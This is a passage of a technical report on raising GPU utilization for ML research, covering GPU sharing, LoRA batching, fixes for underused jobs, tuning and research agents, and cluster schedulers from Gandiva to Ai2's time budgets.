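- **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** combines processes so that their kernels can run side by side on different SMs.
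- **Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own SMs and memory.

Voigtländer, Giffels and colleagues (2025) compared the three in *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications*, using a real particle physics sweep of 414 small training jobs with slightly different settings. The sweep ran on a server with eight A100s.

| Method | Most jobs at once | Epochs per second | Compared with one job per GPU |
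|---|---|---|---|
| One job per GPU | 8 | 1.94 | 1× |
| Time-slicing | 96 | 10.06 | 5.2× |
| MPS | 96 | 18.16 | 9.4× |
| MIG | 56 | 14.14 | 7.3× |

MPS may not always outperform MIG. In a second test, where every job trained for the same number of epochs, both completed about 7.8 times as many jobs per minute as exclusive use. Each job took 16 minutes under MPS instead of 11, so sharing suits a sweep better than a single result that someone is waiting for.

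These models were so small that they barely needed GPUs. The server's CPUs alone, running 64 jobs at once, completed slightly more jobs per minute than the eight A100s did with one job each.

Ordinary training jobs gain much less from sharing. *Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (2025) reports a 58% improvement for a set of small neural-network jobs under MIG, far below the theoretical maximum of seven times. The jobs moved a lot of data between the CPU and the GPU, which was slower in a small part of the chip. In *AEGIS* (2025), Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karatay Demiray and colleagues ran several image-recognition jobs on one A100 with MPS. Running more than three jobs barely raised total throughput and slowed each job considerably.

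Memory also limits how many jobs can share a GPU. Twelve of the physics jobs filled the memory of a 40-gigabyte A100, although each used little of its computing power. Jobs that seem to fit can still run out of memory if their use rises after they start.

AEGIS is a scheduling program that tries to avoid both problems. It checks whether a new job should fit in memory before starting it. Once the job begins to use the GPU, AEGIS monitors it for 30 seconds before deciding whether to add another. It adds no more jobs if SM activity is high and the SMs are also holding many threads or memory is busy. If a job runs out of memory, AEGIS restarts it with more, and eventually on a GPU of its own. With three sets of jobs based on production records, AEGIS finished 27% sooner than exclusive use, which is about 1.4 times the throughput.

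The methods also differ in how well they separate jobs. With MPS, a serious error in one process can stop all the others sharing the GPU, and it is hard to tell how much of the GPU each job is using. MPS also runs processes from only one user at a time, a restriction that Voigtländer and colleagues' cluster avoids by running everybody's jobs under a common account. MIG separates jobs much better, but it divides the GPU into preset sizes that a scheduler can't easily adjust for each new job.

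The cluster has used MPS regularly since May 2024, with four or five jobs on each GPU at busy times. That is well below the twelve in the test, probably because everyday jobs vary more in size than those in a single sweep.

### Many adapters on one language model

Researchers who adapt language models often need a sweep too, and the full model may be too large to copy many times. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, called an adapter. A layer then calculates

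Y = XW + XAB

Since W is the same for every adapter, one GPU can hold a single copy of the model and pass the data for many adapters through it together. This turns many small multiplications by W into one large one. The adapters' own matrices remain small, and *tLoRA* (2026) notes that launching a separate kernel for each would bring back the launch overhead and leave SMs idle. *LoRAFusion* (2025) solves this with a kernel that looks up which adapter each tile belongs to, and uses the same record to send the corrections back to the right adapter.

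*ALTO* (2026) trained 32 adapters for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, 2.5 to 5.1 times as fast as training them one after another. Much of that speedup came from sharing the model. The combined kernel was 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as running each adapter's kernels in turn on a shared model. *PLoRA* (2025) reports increases in throughput of up to 12.8 times, its best result across many models and settings.

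*ALTO* also stops unpromising adapters early, which avoided 72–83% of the training samples in its tests. This reduces the amount of work, a separate benefit from better GPU utilization.

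## Fixing jobs one by one: Microsoft's 400 underused jobs and automated tuning

Many jobs use GPUs poorly because of ordinary faults in their code or settings, which sharing a GPU doesn't correct. In *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs*, Gao, He and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in 400 jobs at Microsoft and judged that small changes to code or scripts would fix 85% of the faults they found. Software can now make some of these changes automatically, but most of the measured gains come from large training jobs.

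The jobs ran on an internal Microsoft service that hundreds of developers in research and product teams used. Gao and colleagues collected every job submitted there during ten days in August 2021. They removed jobs that were still running, had failed or had ended early, then drew 400 at random from those with an average reported utilization of 50% or less. Two researchers separately compared each job's code with its logs and GPU readings to find what the program was doing when utilization dropped.

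They found 706 faults, or almost two per job.

| Cause | Faults | Share | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow transfers from main memory to GPU memory | 197 | 27.9% | keep the data in locked memory |
| Unsuitable batch size | 181 | 25.6% | use larger batches |
| Saving the model while the GPU waits | 116 | 16.4% | save in the background |
| GPUs exchanging data with each other | 50 | 7.1% | exchange less often, or compress the data |
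| Preparing data on CPUs during the job | 28 | 4.0% | prepare it beforehand, or on the GPU |
| Too little GPU memory for more work | 22 | 3.1% | request more GPUs, or use memory-saving software |
| Nine other causes | 112 | 15.9% | various |

The rarer faults include some simple mistakes. One developer made an eight-GPU job sleep for ten minutes after training because he thought his results were still uploading. Another job used only four of its eight GPUs because someone had entered the wrong number in its settings.

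The shares count faults, not lost GPU time, so a fault that wastes ten minutes at the start of a job counts as much as one that slows training for days. Interactive sessions account for only 2.1% of the faults, far less than their share of idle time on some other clusters, but the sample leaves out the many sessions that end when someone stops them.

### Two common faults, step by step

The most common fault concerns how a batch of training data reaches the GPU. In PyTorch's default setting, it happens as follows:

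1. The CPU prepares the batch in ordinary main memory, which the operating system is free to move.
2. The GPU can copy reliably only from memory that is locked in place, so the driver first copies the batch into a locked area.
3. A second copy takes the batch from there to the GPU.
4. The CPU waits for the transfer to finish before it launches more work, so the GPU may run out of kernels.

One PyTorch option puts each batch in locked memory from the start, which removes the extra copy. Another lets the CPU keep working during the transfer. Each takes only a few words of code.

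Saving a model can waste far more time. One job on a single V100 saved its model to remote storage after every epoch. An average epoch lasted 168 seconds:

1. For about 72 seconds, the GPU trained the model.
2. For the other 96 seconds, training stopped while the program copied the model to main memory and sent it over the network.

The GPU could therefore be busy at most 43% of the time, and the job averaged 39.6%. The fix is to save the model to the server's own disk and let a separate thread upload it while training continues. If the local save took ten seconds, an epoch would take 82 seconds instead of 168. But the upload might then take longer than the epoch, so the developer might also have to save less often.

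### What the speedups show

Gao and colleagues tested the three main fixes on two real jobs, each on eight V100s. One trained the language model BERT, and the other trained the image model Swin Transformer. The table shows the effect of adding the fixes one at a time.

| Settings | BERT: speed | BERT: reported utilization | Swin: speed | Swin: reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00× | 55% | 1.00× | 53% |
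| Larger batch | 4.92× | 59% | 3.41× | 62% |
| Saving in the background as well | 7.48× | 84% | 3.82× | 57% |
| Locked memory as well | 7.52× | 86% | 3.95× | 59% |

Swin Transformer ran almost four times as fast, but its reported utilization rose by only five percentage points. Larger batches give the GPU more work in each busy second, which reported utilization doesn't measure. They also shorten training, so start-up and saving take up a larger share of the run.

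Increasing the batch size produced most of the speedup, but it is the hardest of the three changes to make in an experiment. BERT's batch grew from 32 to 768 and Swin's from 8 to 256. If the jobs made the same number of passes through their data, BERT received one twenty-fourth as many updates. Gao and colleagues report that adjusting the learning rate and other settings kept training stable without making the models worse. A researcher comparing a new result with an old one would still have to rerun the old experiment with the new batch size.

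At the original batch sizes, the other two fixes helped much less. Saving in the background made BERT 1.20 times as fast and Swin 1.02 times as fast. Locked memory, the fix for the most common fault, made them 1.15 and 1.03 times as fast, respectively.

The 7.52× figure also slightly overstates the gain from the fixes, because the BERT job already used locked memory and the researchers switched it off to create a baseline. Compared with the job's real settings, the speedup was about 6.5×. These are the best results for two jobs, and the study gives no average speedup for the 400. The results don't cover jobs that already used their GPUs well, which the sample excludes, or failed and killed jobs, which took about 55% of GPU time on Microsoft's Philly cluster.

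The 85% is likewise a share of faults, about 600 of the 706, so small changes wouldn't necessarily recover 85% of the idle time. The remaining faults need better platforms or training software. Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it, since the researchers had to read each job's code and logs by hand.

### Automatic settings and automatic diagnosis

Batch size is relatively easy to tune automatically, because a program can try larger values until the GPU runs out of memory. Gao and colleagues mention two Microsoft tools that do this, DeepSpeed and NNI. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSpeed's tuner and a similar one from NVIDIA test a limited set of documented options on the real cluster. The options include micro-batch size, which a program can usually change without changing the experiment.

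Some data-loading faults are visible in the code before a job starts. Gao and colleagues propose a "code advisor" that would look for disabled memory locking, data read over the network and requests for too many GPUs, and could suggest or make the fix. They did not build one, so its benefit is unknown. Kaczmarski and colleagues conclude that tools must be able to analyze any user's scripts, because only 24% of users in their Warsaw survey often ran code packages released with published papers.

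Other programs diagnose jobs while they run, though somebody still has to fix the problems they find. *Flare* (2025), from the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group, records a training program's activity without requiring changes to its main code, and looks for the cause of a slowdown. On a job with 1,536 GPUs, it produced only 1.5 megabytes of records per GPU. *LLMPrism* (2025) reconstructs the timeline of a training job from network traffic alone, so a cluster's operator can find a slow job without seeing its code. This method has little data to analyze in a single-GPU experiment, which exchanges no data with other GPUs.

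### ATTUNE: an agent that tunes large jobs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Amazon's ATTUNE uses one to speed up training jobs without supervision:

1. It measures the speed of the existing settings, which Fan and colleagues call a recipe.
2. The agent reads the logs and, if necessary, a detailed profile, and states what is limiting the speed.
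3. It changes one setting, or a few that depend on each other, and runs the job for a small number of training steps.
4. It adopts the new recipe only if the gain exceeds the normal variation between runs, usually taken as 3%.
5. A separate program rejects any change known to affect what the model learns. It also rejects a recipe if the model's error at the first step differs by more than 5% from the original.

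The process repeats until the agent finds no more promising changes or uses up its budget of GPU-hours.

On Amazon's own post-training jobs, which adapt pretrained models, ATTUNE's recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast per GPU as those tuned by company experts, and 3.9 times as fast in the best case. Fan and colleagues had developed the system on the same three models, so its results on public recipes are a better test. The table's last column shows how much training, measured at the old speed, must follow for the savings to offset the resources used in tuning.

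| Model | GPUs | Gain in speed | MFU before and after | Cost of tuning, GPU-hours | Training needed to repay it, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 17% | 30.1%, 35.3% | 18 | 122 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 H100 | 26% | 36.4%, 46.0% | 133 | 639 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 164% | 3.2%, 8.5% | 204 | 327 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 34% | 7.2%, 9.7% | 669 | 2,643 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 H100 | none | 26.3%, 26.3% | 173 | never |

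ATTUNE achieved its largest gain on the MiniMax-M2 recipe, which was poorly suited to its new job. The developers had written the recipe for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs, and it kept some of the training data structures in slow CPU memory. ATTUNE moved them to the GPUs and divided the model differently. Recipes that hardware vendors had already tuned for the same chips improved by at most 26%.

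The agent also did better than simpler automatic searches with the same budget. On MiniMax-M2, the best alternative was Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses earlier scores to choose which settings to try next but does not identify why a recipe is slow. With a filter to avoid running out of memory, it gained 56%, compared with ATTUNE's 164%, and used more than twice as many GPU-hours.

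For a small experiment, tuning can use more GPU time than it saves. The smallest tuning campaign in the table used 18 GPU-hours, while a 17% gain on the 32-GPU-hour sweep described at the start of this report would save fewer than five GPU-hours. Tuning can still save time overall if many experiments use the same model and hardware. Amazon has published more than 60 tuned recipes for others to reuse.

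ATTUNE would also rule out the change that contributed most at Microsoft, because it keeps the total batch size fixed to protect the experiment. In tests with deliberate faults, its checks caught all 29 unsafe settings and all five faults in the model's calculations, but missed all nine faults that affected only how the model was updated or how its errors were counted. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend a full training run before anyone uses a recipe in production. They did not test ATTUNE on single-GPU experiments.

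### Do agents leave GPUs idle while they reason?

Agents can also choose and run experiments themselves. If an agent holds GPUs while it reads results and writes code, those GPUs may sit idle. The system described in *AIRA_2* (2026) has this risk because it permanently assigns an H200 to each agent.

Waiting for agents cost almost nothing in the best-documented case on real hardware. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and asked them to improve a small language model. Over 104 hours the agents ran 500 jobs:

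- Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available GPU-hours.
- Reported utilization, averaged over all the available hours, was about 75%.
- Less than 1% of GPU-hours passed with a GPU idle because it was waiting for its agent.

A typical agent turn lasted four seconds, while a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours. ByteDance's software ran every job in the background and sent each result to the agent, so an agent could run several experiments at once. Most of the idle time was inside the jobs. GPUs spent 155 GPU-hours below 10% utilization while they waited for the longest answer in a reinforcement-learning batch, and jobs and evaluations took about 90 GPU-hours to start up.

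The 75% compares well with Philly's 52% of allocated time, but it comes from a single campaign with software designed for this purpose.

Agents without such software have done worse. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents from three companies eight H200s for 12 hours to improve scientific models. GPUs were often idle, and agents ran experiments one after another when they could have run them at the same time. The researchers don't report how much GPU time this wasted, and the agents ran on older models than those in ByteDance's test. Written instructions on research and on managing experiments roughly doubled the average improvement in the scientific models, but the researchers did not measure the effect on GPU use.

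### Busy GPUs and unneeded experiments

Even an agent that keeps its GPUs busy can waste them on experiments it doesn't need. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Salesforce with simulated GPUs. When an agent starts a training job, the simulator replays a recorded run. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the original results, but it needs no real GPU.

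In one task, an agent had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer qualified only if it was fast enough and reduced the model's error by a set amount. After half an hour of training each, it was clear that eight of the nine could not qualify. A careful researcher could have stopped those eight early and finished in about four hours on four GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 available runs, which took 19 hours. Its answer was correct, and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

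Across nine tasks and eight models, agents spent 52% of the GPU time they held on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%, often because an agent started the longest job too late and the other GPUs had nothing to do while it finished. Little of the idle time came from agents being slow to start a waiting job.

Pakhomov and colleagues tried two simple remedies with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5: a sentence telling the agent to keep every GPU busy, and a scheduler that started queued jobs automatically.

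| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | Given a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary work | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Unnecessary work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with no job to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |

Both remedies reduced the kind of idleness they targeted, but the GPUs mostly did unnecessary work during the time they had been idle. The share of necessary work rose by less than one percentage point.

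Other attempts have had similar trouble. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave each agent one A100. Pakhomov and colleagues report that automatic reminders about low utilization lowered the agents' scores in that study. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents with a tool for running jobs in parallel spent their time fixing coordination problems and got worse results than agents that ran one job at a time.

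Pakhomov and colleagues got better results with software that makes an agent list, before it starts, what each job is for and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs, and calls the agent only when a result needs judgment. In a task about memory-saving methods for language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 9.7 hours without this software. With it, short tests ruled out six methods in half an hour, and the agent gave the correct answer after 4.5 hours.

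Across five models, the software removed 82% of the extra time agents took beyond a careful schedule. The reduction was about 90% for three Claude models and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The software worked less well when the plan didn't define how much evidence was enough, or underestimated the longest job.

These percentages don't show how much GPU time agents waste in ordinary research. The researchers started with 28 realistic tasks and kept nine in which the waste was large and remained after the simple remedies. They also adjusted their planning software on the same nine tasks. The careful schedules were made using some information that the agents lacked, such as how long each job would take. No human researchers attempted the tasks, so the results can't show whether agents waste more GPU time than people do.

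### More experiments, and perhaps smaller ones

Agents could also change a cluster's workload by submitting far more small jobs than people do, but no published study appears to have measured this effect. The available studies cover agents running on GPUs set aside for them, and none compares the number, size or utilization of jobs on a shared research cluster before and after its users adopted agents.

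In individual cases, agents have submitted experiments quickly. ByteDance's four agents each averaged about 29 jobs a day. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent typically wrote one long script within the first hour, then let it run more than a hundred experiments without examining any results along the way.

Some of the additional jobs may only repeat old mistakes. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents that build models for tabular data kept running into the same bugs. Pakhomov and colleagues report that in one such system, 46% of attempts hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. Sharing each discovered constraint across all the agent's attempts recovered some of the wasted computing.

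People who use research agents have little reason to run fewer experiments just to save money on the agents. In ByteDance's campaign, the language models that did the research cost $1,074, while the GPU time cost about $10,800. The first $2,400 of total spending raised the best test score from 16 to about 60. The last six points cost about $8,000, and the GPUs were about as busy during that stretch as during the rest of the campaign.

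## Scheduling a research cluster: from Gandiva to Ai2's time budgets

About 150 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) share thousands of NVIDIA H100, B200 and B300 GPUs, and at any moment they request two to three times as many as the institute has. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, describes how GPUs sat idle under the old scheduler despite this demand, and why the institute now gives projects a budget of GPU time.

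Under the old system, every job had a priority level, and users could protect a job from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once, but its other jobs could use any idle GPUs.

Researchers soon found ways around these rules. Some couldn't get GPUs quickly enough for debugging, so they started jobs that did nothing and connected to them when a problem came up. Users also marked more and more jobs as high priority, until every running job had that label and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time. When a server running a protected job needed repairs, an engineer had to negotiate a shutdown with the job's owner. These negotiations eventually took up most of the time that on-call engineers spent on support requests.

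Ai2 first tried tighter control over priorities, then gave important projects their own GPUs. But a team isn't always ready to run something, so these GPUs were sometimes idle while other teams waited.

Each researcher's behavior made sense, because anyone who honestly marked a job as low priority would have waited indefinitely. Ai2 calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which people competing for a shared resource leave everyone worse off.

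### Budgets of GPU time

Under the new system, managers decide who gets GPU time before anyone submits a job:

1. Ai2's leaders give each research effort a share of GPU time, based on how much impact they expect it to have.
2. Managers divide their share among the projects and researchers they are responsible for.
3. The scheduler uses these shares to choose between waiting jobs.
4. Jobs run under a time-slicing contract, so that they can take turns on the GPUs.

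Suppose work on language models gets 50% of the time on 1,000 GPUs. If one project gets half of that, and one researcher gets a tenth of the project's share, she is entitled to 2.5% of the total, or 600 GPU-hours a day. In a fair-share system, other people can use her time when she has nothing to run.

A scheduler of this kind has to keep track of past use. NVIDIA describes two teams with equal priority, where one runs job after job while the other's job never starts. This can happen when the waiting job is large, because smaller jobs take each GPU as it becomes free. NVIDIA's scheduler therefore lowers the score of teams that have recently used a lot of GPU time and raises the score of teams that have been waiting, which evens out their shares over days or weeks.

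Taking turns also requires rules about when the scheduler may stop a job. The University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, for example, lets interactive jobs displace general ones, but only after the general job has run for at least five minutes. Its owner then gets a five-minute warning to save the work, and the job goes back into the queue automatically. Users who can't accept interruptions can choose a protected tier, where jobs run undisturbed for up to two hours. A time limit like this would have prevented Ai2's problem with protected jobs on broken servers.

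Budgets give teams less reason to run placeholder jobs, which use up GPU time they could have spent on experiments, or to mark everything as urgent, which doesn't increase their total. But the system depends on leaders judging well which research deserves GPUs. Ai2 argues that they can debate this in advance, whereas nobody can forecast demand precisely without knowing how the experiments will turn out.

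Two or three jobs competed for every GPU-hour, so almost any scheduler could have kept the GPUs allocated. Ai2 mainly wanted to run the most valuable jobs first, and no measure of GPU utilization would show whether it did.

### Shorter waits are not more computation

A scheduler can improve a cluster in three ways that are easy to confuse: by shortening the time jobs wait, by raising the allocation rate, or by getting more useful arithmetic from each allocated GPU-hour.

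Suppose a ten-hour job and a half-hour job are waiting for the same GPU. The average wait is five hours if the long job goes first and 15 minutes if the short one does. The GPU does 10.5 hours of work either way.

Wang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they simulated running 23,859 jobs from a public 2020 trace under several schedulers. Starting jobs in order of arrival led to an average wait of 14.6 hours. Tiresias, which favors jobs that have used the least GPU time so far, cut this to 48 minutes, but GPU utilization was between 39% and 40% under both.

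### Gandiva: taking turns, packing and moving

Xiao and colleagues designed Gandiva at Microsoft in 2018 mainly to give researchers early results. When the cluster is full, a new job takes turns with a running job on the same GPU, usually for a minute each, instead of waiting for another job to finish.

Gandiva keeps the overhead of switching between jobs low by waiting until the running job is using little GPU memory. Memory use rises and falls within each training step, and in one ResNet-50 job on four GPUs it ranged from 0.3 to 23 gigabytes. At the low point, Gandiva copies the remaining data to main memory and starts the other job. Stopping and resuming took less than a tenth of a second for typical image models and up to a second for large translation models, so switching every minute used at most 2% of GPU time.

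Taking turns can make jobs finish later. If two ten-hour jobs run one after the other, they finish after 10 and 20 hours. If they alternate, both finish after about 20. But the researcher gets an early look at both, which is valuable if she then stops one of them.

Gandiva also has two methods that can increase the amount of work done:

- Packing runs two jobs on a GPU at the same time. Gandiva keeps the arrangement only if their combined speed is higher than when they take turns.
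- Migration moves a running job to other GPUs, for example to bring its GPUs closer together. In tests with ten models, moving a single-GPU job took at most about 3.5 seconds.

Packing helped most when jobs left the GPU idle. Several copies of a small model with 9% reported utilization ran about five times as fast when packed as when they took turns. A job with 62% utilization ran 46% faster when packed, but three jobs with 87% or more ran 11–16% slower.

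Xiao and colleagues tested Gandiva on a real cluster of 180 GPUs with 1,000 artificial jobs, chosen so that average utilization would be about 50%, as at Philly. The average time until a job completed its first 100 training steps fell from 37 minutes to 8, and reported utilization rose from 50.1% to 62.8%. Migration was switched off in this test, so most of the rise in utilization probably came from packing.

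The largest gains were in hyperparameter searches. On four GPUs, Gandiva took 6.5 hours to find a model with 84% accuracy among 374 candidates, compared with 45 hours for an ordinary scheduler. Both schedulers stopped hopeless candidates early, but the ordinary one had to finish training mediocre candidates before it could try new ones. Gandiva tried many at once and gave the two most promising a GPU each. The speedup came from spending less time on poor candidates, and it depended on how hard the target was. In another search with an easy target, both schedulers took 134 minutes.

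*Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) describes Google's software for sharing chips between reinforcement learning jobs. These jobs alternate between generating answers and training on them, which leaves some of the hardware idle at each stage. The software saves one job's state when it pauses and lets another job use the chips in the meantime. In early benchmarks, the share of time the chips were busy rose from about 40% to 70%. Time-slicing does add computation here, because the second job runs when the chips would otherwise be idle.

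### Pollux: more GPUs only when they help

Gandiva leaves a job's batch size alone. Qiao, Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Pollux*, presented a scheduler that adjusts the number of GPUs, the batch size and the learning rate together. Its aim is to maximize

goodput = examples processed per second × statistical efficiency

This is different from the goodput of a flagship run, which measures time lost to failures and restarts. Statistical efficiency is how much the model learns from each example, compared with training at the batch size the user originally chose. Pollux estimates it as

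efficiency = (φ + original batch size) ÷ (φ + new batch size)

Here φ is the noise scale, which measures how much the corrections vary from example to example. When they vary a lot, averaging over a larger batch is worthwhile.

Suppose a job starts on one GPU with a batch of 128 and φ is 1,000. Pollux could give it four GPUs and a batch of 512, which would make it process examples 3.5 times as fast. Efficiency would be 1,128 ÷ 1,512 = 0.75, so the model would learn only 2.6 times as fast, and each GPU-hour would produce 35% less progress than before. If φ rose to 10,000 later in training, the same change would have an efficiency of 0.96 and the model would learn 3.4 times as fast.

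Pollux therefore gives jobs more GPUs when the cluster is quiet, and fewer GPUs with smaller batches when it is busy. It starts every job on one GPU, measures the job's speed and gradient noise as it runs, and recomputes the allocation every minute.

Qiao and colleagues tested it on a real cluster of 64 NVIDIA T4s. They took the arrival times and sizes of 160 jobs from Microsoft's published trace but chose the models themselves.

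| Scheduler | Average time to complete a job | Time to complete all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pollux | 0.76 hours | 16 hours |
| Tiresias, jobs tuned by hand | 1.2 hours | 24 hours |
| Optimus, jobs tuned by hand | 1.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Tiresias, realistic settings | 2.8 hours | 31 hours |
| Optimus, realistic settings | 2.7 hours | 28 hours |

Optimus adjusts the number of GPUs but not the batch size. All the jobs trained to the same accuracy targets, so the last column is good evidence that Pollux got more useful training out of the cluster. It can't show how much of the gain came from allocating more GPUs at quiet times and how much came from using each GPU better.

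Several things limit how far the result applies to research today. Small image-recognition and recommendation models made up 72% of the jobs. Pollux also models only training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, which is impossible for the largest models. A researcher comparing two designs may not want the scheduler to change the batch size halfway through. Pollux lets users keep the batch size fixed, but can then adjust only the number of GPUs.

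*Rubick*, a 2025 system, can also change how a job divides its model among GPUs. On a 64-GPU cluster, it cut the average job completion time by a factor of up to 3.2 but the time to finish all the jobs by a factor of at most 1.4, so much of its advantage probably came from shorter waits.

### DeepShare and readiness-aware scheduling

DeepShare, the scheduler that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, lets teams borrow each other's unused quotas. It has to decide which team gets GPUs back first, and for this it calculates

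assurance = GPUs the team holds under its quota ÷ the smaller of its quota and its current demand

A team with a quota of 20 GPUs that needs 50 and holds 15 has an assurance of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Asking for 500 GPUs would not change this, so teams gain nothing by exaggerating their needs. Teams with the lowest assurance go first. Among jobs from teams with similar assurance, DeepShare starts with those that have the shortest predicted run times, based on each user's earlier jobs. These predictions were off by 32% on average.

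If no GPU is free, DeepShare looks for one that two jobs can share through MPS. One of the two must be a low-priority job running on borrowed capacity. If sharing slows either job too much, DeepShare stops the low-priority one.

In the simulation with the 2020 trace, compared with Lucid, an earlier scheduler that also shares GPUs, DeepShare cut the average wait from 33 minutes to 18 and raised GPU utilization from 55% to 71%. The average completion time fell by only 6%, because most of it was running time. Subtracting the waits gives an average running time of 3.3 hours under DeepShare, about 1% longer than without sharing. Wang and colleagues say DeepShare mainly helps jobs start sooner.

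Every scheduler ran the same simulated jobs, so higher utilization didn't mean more results. On a real cluster with a queue, the GPU time saved could go to other jobs. Wang and colleagues also ran 50 jobs on 16 real A100s. With quota borrowing but no GPU sharing, the whole set finished 24% sooner than with fixed quotas.

A job can also hold GPUs without ever starting to compute. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* examined 40 million records from Alibaba's public ASI trace, cluster-trace-gpu-v2026, and found that 52.7% were of jobs that got their GPUs but never became ready. Becoming ready means downloading the software, starting it and preparing it to run. The paper's readiness-aware scheduler uses nine attributes, such as a job's type and the GPU model it needs, to predict how likely the job is to become ready, and admits the most likely jobs first.

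In a replay of the trace, this cut the share of the cluster's GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 43.6% to 27.2%. The result is a weak guide to lost computation because it counts GPUs when jobs are admitted and ignores how long they hold them. The replay also assumes that a job that never became ready in the records would fail again under a different schedule. On a research cluster, such a scheduler could delay new, untested code, which is most likely to fail but is also what researchers most need to try.

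### Lending idle GPUs in production

Evidence from working research clusters is scarcer. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes one at Runway, a company that makes video-generation models. Each team has reserved GPUs, and a shared queue can borrow any that the team isn't using. In the paper's example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and 0, so the shared queue can run evaluations and experiments on the 64 idle GPUs. When a team wants its GPUs back, the system stops the jobs running on borrowed GPUs, starting with the lowest-priority ones.

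Runway reports that utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points. Kafonek and Dorsey don't define utilization, but the gain was probably in the allocation rate, like the gains from SpotGPU at Alibaba and from GFS, the related scheduler that Duan and colleagues describe.

| System | Evidence | Waits | Allocation rate | Useful arithmetic per GPU-hour held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandiva | testbed, 180 GPUs | first results 77% sooner | no figure | higher when packing works |
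| Pollux | testbed, 64 GPUs | jobs complete 37–50% sooner | higher at quiet times | probably higher, not measured separately |
| DeepShare | simulation and a 16-GPU testbed | 46% shorter than Lucid in simulation | higher, through borrowing | higher when sharing works |
| Readiness-aware scheduling | simulation | shorter only for jobs likely to start | about the same | probably higher, because fewer held GPUs do nothing |
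| Google's time-slicing | early benchmarks | no figure | no figure | higher, through filling gaps |
| Runway's lending | production | no figure | probably over 20 points higher | no change expected |

None of these systems' developers measured MFU across a cluster before and after adopting the system, so the last column is based on reported utilization, training speed or the system's design.

### Interference, memory and the cost of stopping

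Jobs can slow each other down even when each has its own GPU. When Xiao and colleagues ran two language models on neighboring GPUs in one server, both ran 19% slower, but ResNet-50 was unaffected by the same neighbor. Because such effects are hard to predict, Gandiva tries an arrangement and reverses it if it doesn't help. Pollux avoids one kind of interference by never putting two multi-server jobs on the same server.

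Memory limits switching between jobs as well as sharing. Gandiva could switch quickly because the models it ran left almost nothing in GPU memory between steps. A large language model's parameters, and the data its optimizer keeps for each of them, stay in GPU memory throughout training, so switching requires copying much more data.

The time needed to hand over a GPU varies enormously between systems:

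- Gandiva's jobs resumed within about a second on the same server.
- Pollux restarted jobs from saved copies, which took 15 to 120 seconds. Jobs changed GPUs every seven minutes on average, and this added 8% to their running time.
- At Runway, 20 to 30 minutes can pass between the decision to stop borrowed jobs and the start of the owner's job. Programs need time to shut down cleanly, and one request may displace several jobs.
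- Moving a server between Runway's research and customer-service clusters takes 20 to 60 minutes, according to Runway's *Borrowing the Night*. The company keeps the clusters separate so that a faulty research job can't interrupt its service to customers.

If GPUs did nothing useful during a 25-minute handover, each turn would have to last about eight hours to limit the loss of GPU time to 5%. One-minute turns are practical only for jobs that are easy to suspend.

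Lending works only if researchers write programs that save their progress often and can restart. Kafonek and Dorsey call this tolerance for interruption "cultural", because the software alone wasn't enough. Runway had to make clear to researchers that the system could stop any job running on borrowed GPUs.

### Metrics that users can game

A cluster's managers can encourage efficiency by rewarding high utilization, but high utilization is easy to fake. Ai2 repeats a 2011 paper's story about a search company that gave people dedicated machines if they could guarantee to keep them busy, so some users added infinite loops to their programs.

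People can raise even a stricter measure such as MFU by rerunning finished tests, as some xAI teams reportedly did. Priority labels are also easy to inflate, because users give up nothing by marking a job urgent, and managers usually know less than researchers about how much it matters.

DeepShare's assurance formula deals with exaggerated demand, and Ai2's budgets make researchers choose among their own jobs. If unused budget time expired, researchers might run unnecessary experiments to avoid losing it.

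### What spare GPUs are worth

Ai2's placeholder jobs were wasteful, but they met a real need for GPUs at short notice. That need conflicts with full allocation. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one GPU and jobs that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

average job length × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For half-hour jobs, this gives a wait of two hours when the GPU is busy 80% of the time, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. Waits are much shorter when many GPUs serve one queue, because a job can start on whichever GPU is free first, but waits still rise steeply as the cluster fills up.

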